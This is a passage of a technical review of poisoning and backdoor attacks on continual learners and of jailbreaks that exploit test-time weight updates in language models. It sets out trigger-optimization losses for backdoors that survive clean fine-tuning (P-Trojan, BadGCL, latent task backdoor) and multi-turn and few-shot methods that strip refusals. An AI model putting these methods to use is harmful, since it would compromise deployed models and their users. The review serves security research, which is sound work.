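BrainWash targets learners that keep no old data, although a later version by Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2024) reports that it also damages replay methods. Generative replay can also be attacked through its generator, which learns from the same poisoned data as the classifier. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, exploit this by poisoning the data for the task they want the model to forget while the model is learning that task.

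The attacker changes the labels of a small share of the current task's images and hides a trigger in each. A classifier trained on these data misclassifies only images that contain a trigger, so it passes a test on clean images. The generator then learns to imitate the data, including the mislabelled images. If it reproduces the wrong labels but loses the triggers, the images it generates for the next round of training look ordinary but have wrong labels. The classifier then starts to misclassify clean images of the old task, and by then the developer no longer has the original data.

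The plan fails if the generator copies the trigger accurately, because the classifier will keep associating the errors with the trigger. Kang and colleagues found that generators easily reproduced a fixed square, and also shapes with random colours and positions. They therefore used an input-aware trigger, which a separate network computes from each image. This network trains alongside a classifier on three kinds of example: clean images, images with their own trigger and a wrong label, and images with another image's trigger and the correct label. The last kind ensures that a trigger works only on its own image. An additional loss term keeps the triggers different from one another, so the generator has little regular pattern to learn.

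Kang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the victim's weights or the replayed images, but can train surrogates of the classifier and the generator. They also assume the victim has a separate generator for each task, which makes the attack harder because each generator can be poisoned only once. They report that the attack caused forgetting on four standard datasets while accuracy on the current task stayed high. Plain label flipping could not do both. Flipping a quarter of the labels on split MNIST reduced accuracy on current tasks to below 20% from the second task onwards, which a developer would notice immediately.

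This attack needs a trigger on the poisoned images during training, but not on the victims' inputs afterwards. It is therefore a different threat from the backdoors of Umer and colleagues, which require someone to add the trigger to each test image.

### What small image benchmarks leave open

Learners' accuracy before an attack varies widely between studies, which makes the damage hard to compare. On five rotated-digit tasks without an attack, EWC kept 88% accuracy on Task 1 in Umer and Polikar's experiments but 63% in Liu and Ditzler's. A fall from 63% to 56% may be a poor guide to how much an attack would harm a well-tuned learner.

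The assumption that nobody can test old tasks also need not hold for many developers. If a developer keeps 200 test images for each task, the standard error at 90% accuracy is about 2 points, so the 30-point loss that Han and colleagues caused would be obvious. The 7.5-point loss that PACOL caused in EWC would be about twice the standard error, which is larger at that learner's lower accuracy, so a developer could easily dismiss it as chance. Privacy rules may forbid keeping even 200 images, for example of patients, but benchmarks built from public digit images cannot show how common such restrictions are.

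The benchmarks also divide the data into tasks with sharp boundaries. In BrainWash and in Han and colleagues' attack, the attacker knows exactly which task comes next and alters all of that task's training images but no others. In a continuous stream from many sources, an attacker would control a smaller share of the data, and clean data related to the old task might keep arriving. Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of poisoned images and found less forgetting when it was smaller, but they kept the sharp task boundaries.

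The largest gap in the evidence is scale. Abbasi and colleagues motivate their attack partly with large language models, which developers extend with new web data and cannot afford to retrain from scratch, but they tested it only on a ResNet-18 with images no more than 84 pixels wide. Developers of language models also rely mostly on replay and added parameters, while BrainWash and Han and colleagues' attack were designed for penalty methods. If each task has its own adapter and the main model stays frozen, training on a poisoned task cannot change the weights that older tasks use. An attacker could erase an old skill only if the developer kept updating the same adapter, or the main weights, as new data arrived.

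## Do planted backdoors survive later training?

Umer and colleagues' experiments left open whether a planted backdoor survives clean training. Many attackers would get only one brief chance to plant a backdoor, such as a single batch of contributed data or a single model uploaded to a public site. Later training changes the weights and can remove the backdoor, but the penalties and replay that protect old skills may also preserve it.

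A short calculation shows what matters. Let $\mathcal{L}_b$ be the loss on inputs that carry the trigger, which is low as long as the backdoor works. If later clean training changes the weights by $\delta$, then for small changes

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b \approx g_b^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_b\,\delta$$

where $g_b$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_b$ and $H_b$ is its curvature. Once the attacker has fully implanted the backdoor, $g_b$ is close to zero and the second term dominates. Near a minimum this term is positive, so most weight changes weaken the backdoor, and a change twice as large does about four times the damage. Penalty methods make $\delta$ smaller. Replay lets the weights move but steers them towards values that still work on old tasks.

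An attacker can help a backdoor survive later training by storing it in weights that this training barely changes, finding a region of low curvature, or choosing a trigger for which clean training lowers the backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_b$.

### How ordinary backdoors fade

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) found that three existing backdoors, planted in the first of five tasks, succeeded less often as the model learned more tasks. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class tasks and trained a ResNet-18 with learning without forgetting (LwF), which penalizes changes in the model's predictions for old tasks. The first attack, BadNets, puts a fixed patch on some training images and gives them a wrong label. The second varies the patch from image to image, and the third uses a nearly invisible trigger and leaves the labels correct. Averaged over the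 five tasks, the attacks succeeded 75%, 74% and 73% of the time, respectively.

Guo and colleagues followed a picture of a dog through the sequence of tasks as models trained with generative replay (DGR). The trigger stopped working at Task 2 for the clean-label attack, at Task 3 for BadNets and at Task 4 for the varying patch. Heat maps showed that the image regions behind the predictions shifted from the patch to the dog's face.

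Averages near 75% may overstate how much of a backdoor is left. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a longer sequence of tasks on graph data, where the model classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. They planted eight existing graph backdoors in the first of 35 two-class tasks and trained a replay learner on the rest. In the task-incremental version, the model is given each input's task, so it chooses between two labels. The attacks still succeeded 50–55% of the time after the last task. In the class-incremental version, the model chooses among all 70 labels, and the attacks succeeded about 3% of the time. A trigger that merely confuses a two-way classifier would produce the attacker's label about half the time, so the 50–55% rate may be little better than chance. Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tasks also had only two classes each.

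Later training erases more of a backdoor when it changes the model's weights more. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024), a BadNets backdoor in an image classifier started at a 99.6% success rate. Fine-tuning on clean data cut this to 14.1% with a learning rate of 0.005 and to 1.8% with a rate of 0.01. A backdoor that blended its trigger into the whole image lasted longer, with success rates of 58.3% and 8.5% at the same two learning rates.

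The same paper uses this weakness to create lasting backdoors. The attacker first trains on data that include the poison, then on clean data alone, using continual learning methods to keep the backdoor from fading. The released model has therefore already gone through the kind of training the victim will apply. Both backdoors then kept a 100% success rate after fine-tuning at either rate, while accuracy on clean images remained above 91%. This held even for the variant that used no continual learning method in the second step, so the order of training seems to matter more than the choice of continual learning method.

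### Storing the backdoor in stable neurons

Guo and colleagues' own attack, the latent task backdoor, relies on the first of the attacker's options. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five CIFAR-10 tasks with A-GEM, a replay method that stores old examples. After Task 1, they used the Fisher matrix, the importance measure in EWC, to pick 200 neurons important for that task, and picked another 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random ones by 0.36. If the curvature were the same for both groups, the second term of the formula would be about 50 times smaller for the important neurons.

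Unlike EWC, A-GEM has no penalty to hold these weights in place, but the tasks mostly used different neurons. The largest overlap between any two tasks was 6.4%, so learning later tasks required little change to the neurons that Task 1 depended on. More similar tasks might share more neurons and disturb the backdoor more.

The attacker controls the training of one task, usually the first, and proceeds in three steps. They calculate the importance scores on clean data and keep roughly the top 2% of neurons as candidates. They select 70% of the candidates if the victim uses a penalty method and 90% if the victim uses replay, since weights drift further under replay. Finally, they add a small fixed value to the weights of the selected neurons and train with the loss

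$$\ell = \mathcal{L}(x^+, y^+) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathcal{L}(x,y)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where $x^+$ is an image with the trigger, $y^+$ is the attacker's label, and $x$ and $y$ are a clean image and its true label. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so the clean images affect training only when their loss exceeds $\varepsilon$, which Guo and colleagues set to a tenth of the backdoor loss. All later tasks use clean data and ordinary training.

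In the main test, the attacker put a 4×4-pixel black square on 5% of the first task's images. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on the five CIFAR-10 tasks. The success rates appear to be averages over the task sequence, so success after the last task may be lower.

| Learner | How it protects old tasks | Attack success | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
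| SI | Penalty on weight changes | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| EWC | Penalty on weight changes | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| LwF | Penalty on changed predictions | 90% | 88% | 83% |
| XdG | Different active neurons for each task | 82% | 86% | 78% |
| DGR | Replay of generated examples | 89% | 64% | 63% |
| A-GEM | Replay of stored examples | 93% | 91% | 88% |

When Guo and colleagues put the trigger in randomly chosen neurons instead, the loss on triggered images rose sharply from Task 2 onwards, which supports their explanation. Their clearest result for the end of a task sequence comes from a text classifier built on BERT, a pre-trained language model, and trained with XdG on ten topic-classification tasks. The trigger was a baseball player's name in posts about hockey. The attack succeeded 93.4% of the time on average, but 85% of the time at the last task. A physical trigger, an orange ball placed in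 the scene, worked 86% of the time with LwF and 82% with DGR.

This attack requires changing the loss and editing weights, so a data supplier who can only add images could not carry it out. The plausible attacker is someone who publishes a pre-trained model that others train further. Guo and colleagues also describe a blind version that hides malicious loss code in a shared software library. Its success rates are similar, but the code runs during every task, so this version does not test whether a backdoor can survive clean training.

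### Making clean training reinforce the trigger

P-Trojan, an attack on language models by Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, uses the first term of the formula. If the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss point in similar directions, a training step that lowers one also lowers the other. The attacker therefore searches for a trigger $\tau$, a short string of tokens added to the end of the prompt, that maximizes the cosine similarity

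$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \frac{G_b^\top G_c}{\|G_b\|\,\|G_c\|}$$

where $G_b$ and $G_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor and clean losses with respect to the last layer's output. The search swaps tokens one after another and keeps the combination with the highest similarity. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on clean and triggered examples together and releases it.

The tests used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. To plant the backdoor, the attacker used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, to train the model to answer triggered prompts with a fixed refusal. The victim then fine-tuned the model twice on clean data, first on SST-2 and then on mathematics and programming problems, with some SST-2 data replayed. Each cell gives the attack's success at release, after the first round and after the second.

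| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets with rare tokens | 100 → 70 → below 30% | 46 → 0 → 0% | 87 → 4 → 2% |
| Trigger optimized only for the refusal | 100 → 91 → 15% | 100 → 4 → 17% | 100 → 77 → 29% |
| BadEdit, which edits the weights directly | 69 → 48 → 51% | 53 → 54 → 52% | 49 → 53 → 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 99% | 100 → 100 → 100% | 100 → 100 → 100% |

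Cui and colleagues measured a gradient similarity of 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for BadNets, and they attribute the difference in persistence to this gap. The explanation is incomplete because it implies that clean training should have strengthened the BadNets backdoor slightly, since 0.20 is still positive, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The attacker also optimizes the similarity before implanting the backdoor, and the gradients change as the weights change.

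Part of the result may still have a simpler explanation. An optimized string of tokens can sometimes produce the attacker's output on an unpoisoned model, in which case there is no backdoor for later training to remove. The results do not include attack success on the unpoisoned model. However, the trigger optimized only for the refusal did fade, so optimization alone does not make a trigger last.

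One experiment varied how the victim protected old skills during the second round on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Ordinary fine-tuning without SST-2 data reduced the backdoor's success to 67% and accuracy on SST-2 to 81%. With replay of clean SST-2 examples, success was 100% and accuracy was 88%. Freezing part of the model also kept success at 100% and raised SST-2 accuracy to 95%, but accuracy on the programming problems fell from 46% to 10%. The replayed examples contained no triggers, but the backdoor survived because its trigger was tied to the clean skill they reinforced.

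After both rounds of training, the largest model with the P-Trojan backdoor solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor, although Cui and colleagues say that P-Trojan preserves clean accuracy. With the order of the rounds reversed, the backdoored model solved 58% and the attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the loss may come from the training schedule rather than the backdoor.

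### Poisoning only the first task of a graph learner

BadGCL, an attack by Li and colleagues, extends the idea to continual learners on graphs. A graph neural network classifies a node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. The trigger is a small group of extra nodes attached to the target node, which changes the information the target receives. Because this signal passes through several layers, the attacker has to keep it stable across them as well as through later training.

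The attacker controls only the first task, but during that task they can see and change everything, including the loss and the weight updates. They first train the network on clean data. With the weights fixed, they then optimize the trigger graph $\Delta$ by solving

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{bd} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{MI} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{prop} + \lambda_3\mathcal{R}_{str}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ rewards the attacker's chosen label, $\mathcal{L}_{prop}$ keeps the trigger's effect similar from layer to layer, and $\mathcal{R}_{str}$ limits how densely connected the trigger is. The second term does the job that cosine similarity does in P-Trojan:

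$$\mathcal{L}_{MI} = -\log\frac{\exp(q_0/\kappa)}{\sum_{r=0}^{R}\exp(q_r/\kappa)}$$

where $q_0$ is the similarity between the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient for the whole task, $q_1$ to $q_R$ are its similarities to clean gradients from random subsets of the data, and $\kappa$ is a scaling constant. The loss is low when the backdoor gradient matches the first much better than the others. Finally, the attacker briefly fine-tunes the network on clean nodes and a small share of poisoned ones, and has no further access.

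Li and colleagues tested two replay learners, PDGNNs and CaT, and one penalty learner, SSRM, on sequences of 20 or 35 tasks. They also adapted the latent task backdoor and P-Trojan to graphs. The table below gives the range of success rates across these learners and datasets after the last task. The class-incremental column includes only the replay learners. The last column gives the class-incremental accuracy of PDGNNs on the 35-task sequence, where accuracy without an attack was 78%.

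| Attack in the first task | Success, task-incremental | Success, class-incremental | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight existing graph backdoors | 47–69% | 3–7% | 14–19% |
| Latent task backdoor, adapted | 78–85% | 3–6% | 39% |
| P-Trojan, adapted | 85–91% | 58–68% | 59% |
| BadGCL | 97–100% | 95–100% | 78% |

BadGCL lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points in any of these comparisons. The accuracy figures for the competing attacks are harder to believe. Poisoning a small share of nodes in one task out of 35 should not cut average accuracy over all 35 from 78% to below 20%, especially in a learner that keeps replaying clean data. The adapted versions of these attacks may have damaged the network in ways the originals would not, which makes BadGCL's lead less meaningful.

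The ablations support part of the explanation. Without the gradient term, the backdoor persisted only weakly. Without the layer-stability term, class-incremental success fell only from 98.7% to 92.5%, so the special treatment of graphs contributes less. BadGCL still reached 93.0% class-incremental success when Li and colleagues put the whole task sequence, including the poisoned task, in random order.

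In another experiment, the learner trained on the first task again as its 5th, 10th or 15th task, and the backdoor grew stronger each time. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that revisiting harmless data reinforces the backdoor, as replay did in Cui and colleagues' test. But they also describe the repeated data as "the poisoned first task", and if it still contained the poisoned nodes, the learner was in effect poisoned a second time.

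### Prompts, anchors and contrastive learning

A backdoor can spread through learned prompts even though the main network stays frozen and each input uses only a few prompts from a shared pool. *Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) considers a learner that receives data from several suppliers, one of them malicious. The attack exploits the shared pool. If the model selects the same prompts for the malicious supplier's triggered images as for other suppliers' images, whatever those prompts learned about the trigger carries over to the other suppliers' data.

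To prepare for later training, the attacker optimizes the trigger against simulations of the victim both as a fixed model and as one that keeps learning. The attack also uses binary cross-entropy loss, which scores each class separately, to keep the trigger from becoming adversarial noise. This addresses the ambiguity in P-Trojan's results, since noise that fools any model is not evidence that a backdoor persists. Nguyen and colleagues report that the attack works on several benchmark datasets and continual learners.

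Labels also change from task to task, so a trigger tied to one label may be useless later. CBACL, a controllable backdoor attack by Gao and Liu, instead ties the trigger to anchor features, which are fixed reference points in the network's internal representation. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a version of it to test a defence in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*. Their version poisons 5% of the data in each attacked task, blends the trigger into the image, and uses a loss that pulls the features of triggered images towards a target region. As Li and colleagues point out, CBACL's attacker may intervene in several tasks. High success under those conditions would not show that a backdoor survives on its own, so it isn't comparable with the results for the latent task backdoor or BadGCL.

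Two 2026 papers on connected devices make stronger claims than their evidence supports. In *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, Salish and Kuniyilh (2026) argue that replay and penalties make backdoors last for years, but they never measure the backdoor after further tasks. They trained a small network to detect attacks in network traffic, using SI to protect old knowledge. A second network generated triggers designed to make poisoned data affect SI's importance scores in the same way as clean data. The trigger degraded the detector. With 20% of the normal-traffic data poisoned, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7 on triggered data. On clean data it was 0.91 or 0.93 (the text and the table differ), compared with 0.94 for an unpoisoned model.

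Contrastive continual learners place similar inputs close together in an internal representation and try to preserve those distances over time. In *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, Tim and Kuniyilh (2026) argue that a backdoor which moves triggered inputs into the target class's cluster would be preserved along with the cluster, and they rank contrastive learners as more vulnerable than other continual learners. The mechanism is plausible, and CBACL's anchors rely on something similar. But the paper contains no experiments, and they acknowledge that formal models of how backdoors decay do not yet exist.

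### Which learners keep backdoors best?

The latent task backdoor did about equally well against penalty and replay methods, even though a penalty method can change weights much less. Guo and colleagues found that weights in a small network changed by 3.93 on their measure under EWC, a penalty method, and by 9.52 under A-GEM, a replay method. On the ResNet-18, the backdoor averaged 90.8% against penalty methods, a group in which they include XdG, and 89.4% against replay. However, the attacker used more neurons against replay learners, so the test does not show what would have happened with equal effort.

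On graphs, replay learners kept backdoors slightly better than the penalty learner did. On the 35-task sequence, the adapted P-Trojan finished at 89% and 91% success against the two replay learners and 85% against the penalty learner. The penalty learner also kept ordinary skills less well. Without an attack, it lost an average of 3.0 points of accuracy to forgetting, compared with less than one point for the replay learners. Together with Cui and colleagues' replay experiment, this suggests that a backdoor's survival depends mostly on how well the learner retains the task in which the attacker planted it, whichever method the learner uses. Plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, removes backdoors most reliably but also erases useful skills.

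Lin and colleagues argue that methods that freeze a separate module for each task should keep a backdoor indefinitely, because later training doesn't change the frozen weights. The trigger would then work only when the system sends an input to the affected module. XdG, which switches on different neurons for each task, had the lowest attack success rate of the six learners on CIFAR-10, perhaps for a related reason.

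Results differ most on the latent task backdoor, which succeeded about 90% of the time in the original image experiments but only 3–6% of the time in Li and colleagues' class-incremental tests on graphs. Some of the gap probably comes from the number of labels the model chooses among, since Guo and colleagues tested the attack only where the system knows the task. The rest could come from the move to graphs or from a poor adaptation of the attack, which is hard to rule out because clean accuracy fell from 78% to 39%. Testing the original attack on images, with the model choosing among all labels, would separate these explanations.

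## What happens when a language model updates its weights on what users type?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. The model's weights store the effect of this training, so a service that updates the weights during use can weaken it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. When the weights are fixed, a jailbreak works only through the text of the conversation. If the service trains on that text, the attacker can also influence the answer by changing the weights.

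The size of the effect depends on what the update trains the model towards. The earlier two-class example can show this. Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ now be the probability that the model complies with a harmful request, and suppose that it complies one time in a thousand, which means $z = -6.9$. An update that trains the model towards a supplied compliant answer lowers $-\log p$ and moves the score by

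$$\Delta z = \eta\,(1-p) \approx 0.999\,\eta$$

An entropy minimization step would move $z$ by $\eta\,z\,p(1-p) \approx -0.007\,\eta$, making refusal slightly more likely. Training on the supplied answer moves $z$ more than 100 times as far towards answering, and the step is largest when the model is most likely to refuse. The user's question contains no answer, so if the model trains on the question alone, any effect on refusals is a side effect of changing weights that it also uses to decide whether to refuse.

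### Updates that last for one answer

Most test-time training for language models is episodic, so the system restores the original weights after each answer. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested how this affects refusals. The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative log-probability of a text $s$ after a context $c$:

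$$\mathcal{L}(s \mid c;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(s \mid c)$$

Researchers have defined three threat models for attacks on models that train on user input, which differ in the text that the model trains on. In the self-supervised setting, the model trains only on the user's request. In the few-shot setting, the user supplies a handful of examples. In the generation-phase setting, the user supplies the opening words of the answer to the request. Each setting corresponds to a method that other researchers have proposed for making models more capable.

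The experiments cover 50 harmful requests and seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answers each request ten times, and ASR@10 is the share of requests for which at least one answer is harmful. The table gives averages over the seven models when the updates changed only a LoRA adapter.

| Threat model | What the model trains on before answering | Average ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
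| No update | Nothing | 4% |
| Self-supervised | The harmful request | 17% |
| Few-shot | Five other harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant answer | 95% |
| Generation-phase | The opening words of a compliant answer to the request | 93% |

The rise from 4% to 17% is the more surprising result because nobody supplied any training material beyond the request. It is also less robust than it looks, because Antonelli and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 gradient steps and used the best number for each model when calculating the average. If every model takes the same number of steps, the average is between 6% and 13%, depending on the number.

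The results also differed widely between models. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2% to 38% after one step but fell to 4% after five, and Llama 3 8B rose from 2% to 22%. Llama 3 70B went from 4% to 8%, which is two more requests out of 50. Qwen3 32B stayed at 2%, and Gemma 7B ended slightly below its starting point. The two largest models may resist this kind of update, but Antonelli and colleagues reused settings from smaller models for them, so a better-tuned update might have had more effect.

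ASR@10 gives an attacker ten tries at each request, so it can make a modest change look large. After one step, 17.8% of Qwen2.5 7B's individual answers were harmful. If every request had been equally likely to get a harmful answer, ten tries would have produced at least one for about 86% of requests, but the measured figure was 38%. So the update removed refusals for some requests but left them intact for most.

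The results with supplied training material do not depend on choosing the best number of steps. Using five steps for every model still gave an average ASR@10 of 94.9% in the few-shot setting. The two largest models were vulnerable in this setting too, at 94% for Llama 3 70B and 78% for Qwen3 32B. In both settings, an average of about 75% of individual answers were harmful, again with each model at its best step count. On JailbreakBench, a separate set of 100 harmful requests, the averages were 86% and 89%.

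To separate the effect of the update from the effect of the examples, Antonelli and colleagues placed the same five examples in the conversation as earlier turns and left the weights alone. The average ASR@10 was 10.9%, and five of the seven models refused every request, so the attack works through the weights. Updating on one example was often enough, and Llama 3 8B reached an ASR@10 of 98% after five steps. The examples also didn't have to resemble the final request. When the model trained on one category of harm, such as cybercrime, and was tested on another, ASR@10 exceeded 85% for almost every pair. This fits the two-class calculation, since the update trains the model to begin a compliant answer and that opening is much the same for any request.

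Antonelli and colleagues also conclude that the updated model becomes more compliant overall, because it refuses fewer harmless questions on sensitive topics. Qwen3 8B's refusal rate on such questions fell from 12.8% to 0.1%. But refusals rose in other results from the same experiment. After five few-shot steps with LoRA, Llama 3 8B refused 58% of the harmless questions, up from 30%, while 62% of its answers to the harmful questions were harmful. This could happen if the judge mistook broken text for refusals, but the experiments do not show whether it did.

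### Broken answers and the 13-point correction

Training on one short text can overfit a model so badly that it repeats the opening words it has just learned or produces gibberish. These answers are harmless, but they often start like compliant ones, and an automated judge can misclassify them as harmful. Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken answers from their own experiments to 300 responses that people had already labelled. Their judge classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%.

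The paper's claim that standard judges overestimate attack success by up to 13 percentage points is based on a 13-point drop in the judge's accuracy after the researchers added broken answers to a test set. The size of the drop depends on how many they added, and another 50 would have lowered accuracy to about 68%. The experiment doesn't measure how much the success rates in the table would rise without the correction, which depends on how often each attack breaks the model's output. All the success rates above already exclude broken answers, because they count only answers that a second check accepts as real text.

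The correction may also explain why more gradient steps sometimes made an attack look weaker. Antonelli and colleagues ran their attacks on Tinker, a commercial service on which customers fine-tune open-weight models. In the few-shot setting, ASR@10 for Qwen3 8B fell from 56% after five steps to 2% after ten, while for GPT-OSS 120B it rose from 86% to 100%. Training on the request alone had no effect on either model. The attack cost less than two dollars. Customers of such a service always choose their own training data, so the result applies more directly to fine-tuning services than to chat assistants.

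### Updates that last for a conversation

A chat service that adapts to its users might keep its weight changes between messages so that it can learn from the whole conversation. An attacker could then influence the model over several messages, without supplying examples or answers. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a service that answers each message, takes one gradient step on that message, and keeps the resulting adapter until the conversation ends. The attacker has the same access as any other user and knows only that the service adapts within a session.

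The service uses an existing update rule that lowers the model's perplexity on the message. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and $s_t$, its logarithm, is the average negative log-probability per token for message $t$. Each message gets a weight

$$w_t = \lambda\,e^{\,s_t-\tau} \quad \text{if } s_t > \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

so the service learns more from messages that surprise the model and skips the predictable ones. Here $\lambda$ is a scaling constant and $\tau$ is the threshold. The model's own replies do not enter the training data.

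Feng and colleagues' attack, Progressive Test-Time Adaptation Poisoning (P-TAP), is a conversation of twelve messages that starts harmlessly and moves in small steps towards a harmful request in the last message. Multi-turn jailbreaks of this kind already work on fixed models, since each reply makes the next request look more natural. To isolate the effect of the updates, they ran every conversation twice with identical user messages, once with the service training on the first eleven and once without updates. They used 100 harmful behaviours and wrote all the messages in advance, so the attacker could not react to the replies.

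Each cell in the table gives ASR@10 for the final request. The last column covers three control conditions in which the model answered the same attack messages but trained on other text.

| Model | No updates | Updates on the attack messages | Updates on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 85% | 64–72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 85% | 58–74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 51% | 21–30% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 19% | 43% | 14–28% |

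The average gain from the updates was 22.25 points, and 13.00 points for a single answer without random sampling. On the Qwen models, the conversation alone accounted for most of the attack's success, so the updates made a successful jailbreak somewhat more reliable. On Llama and Gemma, the updates more than doubled ASR@10.

The control conditions show that the content of the training text matters. They replaced that text with harmless messages on the same topic, harmful messages from a different category, or ordinary instructions. None of these moved ASR@10 by more than 11 points from the rate without updates, and sometimes the rate fell. With 100 behaviours, chance can move a rate by several points, so most of these differences are weak evidence that the text had an effect. The 10-point rise in Llama's rate after training on harmless messages about the same topic could be a small real effect.

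A first-order approximation explains why the text has to be both harmful and on topic. If $\phi_0$ is the adapter at the start, $\Delta\phi_t$ is its change after message $t$, and $y$ is a compliant answer to the final request, then

$$\log p_{\phi_{11}}(y) - \log p_{\phi_0}(y) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{11} \Delta\phi_t^\top\, \nabla_\phi \log p_{\phi_0}(y)$$

with the conversation held fixed. Each message helps the attacker to the extent that its update points in the same direction as an update that would make the compliant answer more likely. P-Trojan's attacker optimized a similar alignment between gradients to make a backdoor last. Here the attacker gets it by writing about the subject of the final request.

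Raising the threshold $\tau$ from 0 to 3 changed the success rates by at most four points. Feng and colleagues present this as a sign that the result does not depend on $\tau$, but the test is weak because almost every attack message was above the higher threshold. The change therefore mainly divided all the weights by about 20, and their optimizer, a variant of Adam, cancels most of this constant factor.

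### What the updates change in a conversation

The updates can affect the final answer through the adapter that writes it and through the earlier replies, which stay in the conversation. Feng and colleagues separated the two effects on Qwen3-8B by combining the history from one version of a conversation with the adapter from the other. ASR@10 was 67% with neither change, 71% with only the updated adapter, 80% with only the replies from the updated conversation, and 85% with both, so most of the gain came through the earlier replies. For a single answer, the adapter had the larger effect, raising success from 59% to 66% on its own, while the altered replies alone raised it to 60%.

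The updated adapter had an effect even without the preceding conversation. Given only the final request, the model had an ASR@10 of 5% with the original adapter and 35% with the updated one. But the effect was narrow. With a single answer per request, the attack succeeded 2.1% of the time on the final requests of the other 99 behaviours, compared with 8% on the adapter's own request and 1% with the original adapter. The few-shot attack, however, transferred across categories of harm. P-TAP probably transfers less because it trains the model only on questions about one subject and never on the beginning of an answer.

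Other kinds of conversation gave the attacker no such advantage. Feng and colleagues tested two existing multi-turn jailbreaks that avoid explicitly harmful content until the final message. Updates changed ASR@10 by between −16 and +4 points with the first, and moved no measure by more than 2.5 points with the second. Sending the final harmful request at every turn also had little effect on three of the models, but attack success on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4% to 26%. Antonelli and colleagues found similar differences between models trained on the harmful request alone, with a closely related Llama model among the most affected.

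The order of the messages mattered less than their content. Shuffling them weakened the attack whether or not the model updated its weights, but the updates still added 16 to 26 points to ASR@10. Feng and colleagues also report that a filter on incoming messages flagged all 100 sequences before the final request, while a perplexity-based detector missed every successful attack.

### Rewarding the most common answer

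Some methods train a model on its own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which dates from 2025, the model answers each unlabelled question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Responses that match it earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The model then changes its weights to make the rewarded responses more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

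where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to question $x$, and $r(y)$ is the reward. The method has raised scores on mathematics competitions. But if harmful requests are among the questions, the vote also decides whether to reinforce refusing or complying.

The two-class example shows what to expect. Let $p$ again be the probability that the model complies, and suppose that all compliant responses count as one answer and all refusals as another. If $q$ is the probability that compliance wins the vote, and the influence of any one response on the vote is small, the average update is

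$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

With 64 votes, $q$ is close to 0 when $p$ is well below one half and close to 1 when $p$ is well above it. A model that complies 22% of the time therefore moves towards refusing, and one that complies 82% of the time moves towards complying. Like entropy minimization, the rule strengthens whatever the model already does most often.

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed about 50 jailbreak prompts into a set of competition mathematics questions, ran TTRL on the mixture, and measured how often the model gave harmful answers to jailbreak prompts it had not trained on. They did this with three collections of jailbreaks, the third of which other researchers had tuned against Llama 3 8B. Training on mathematics questions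 alone changed the rate of harmful answers by no more than three points in 13 of 15 comparisons.

The table gives the rate of harmful answers before and after training with the jailbreak prompts. The last two columns give accuracy on the mathematics questions after ordinary TTRL and the range of accuracy across the three collections when jailbreak prompts were present.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts | Maths, no jailbreaks | Maths, with jailbreaks |
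|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 5% | 41 → 3% | 74 → 0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 10% | 36 → 2% | 82 → 94% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 2% | 6 → 1% | 18 → 0% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 1% | 35 → 16% | 8 → 0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% |
| Llama 8B | 1 → 1% | 3 → 0% | 90 → 88% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% |

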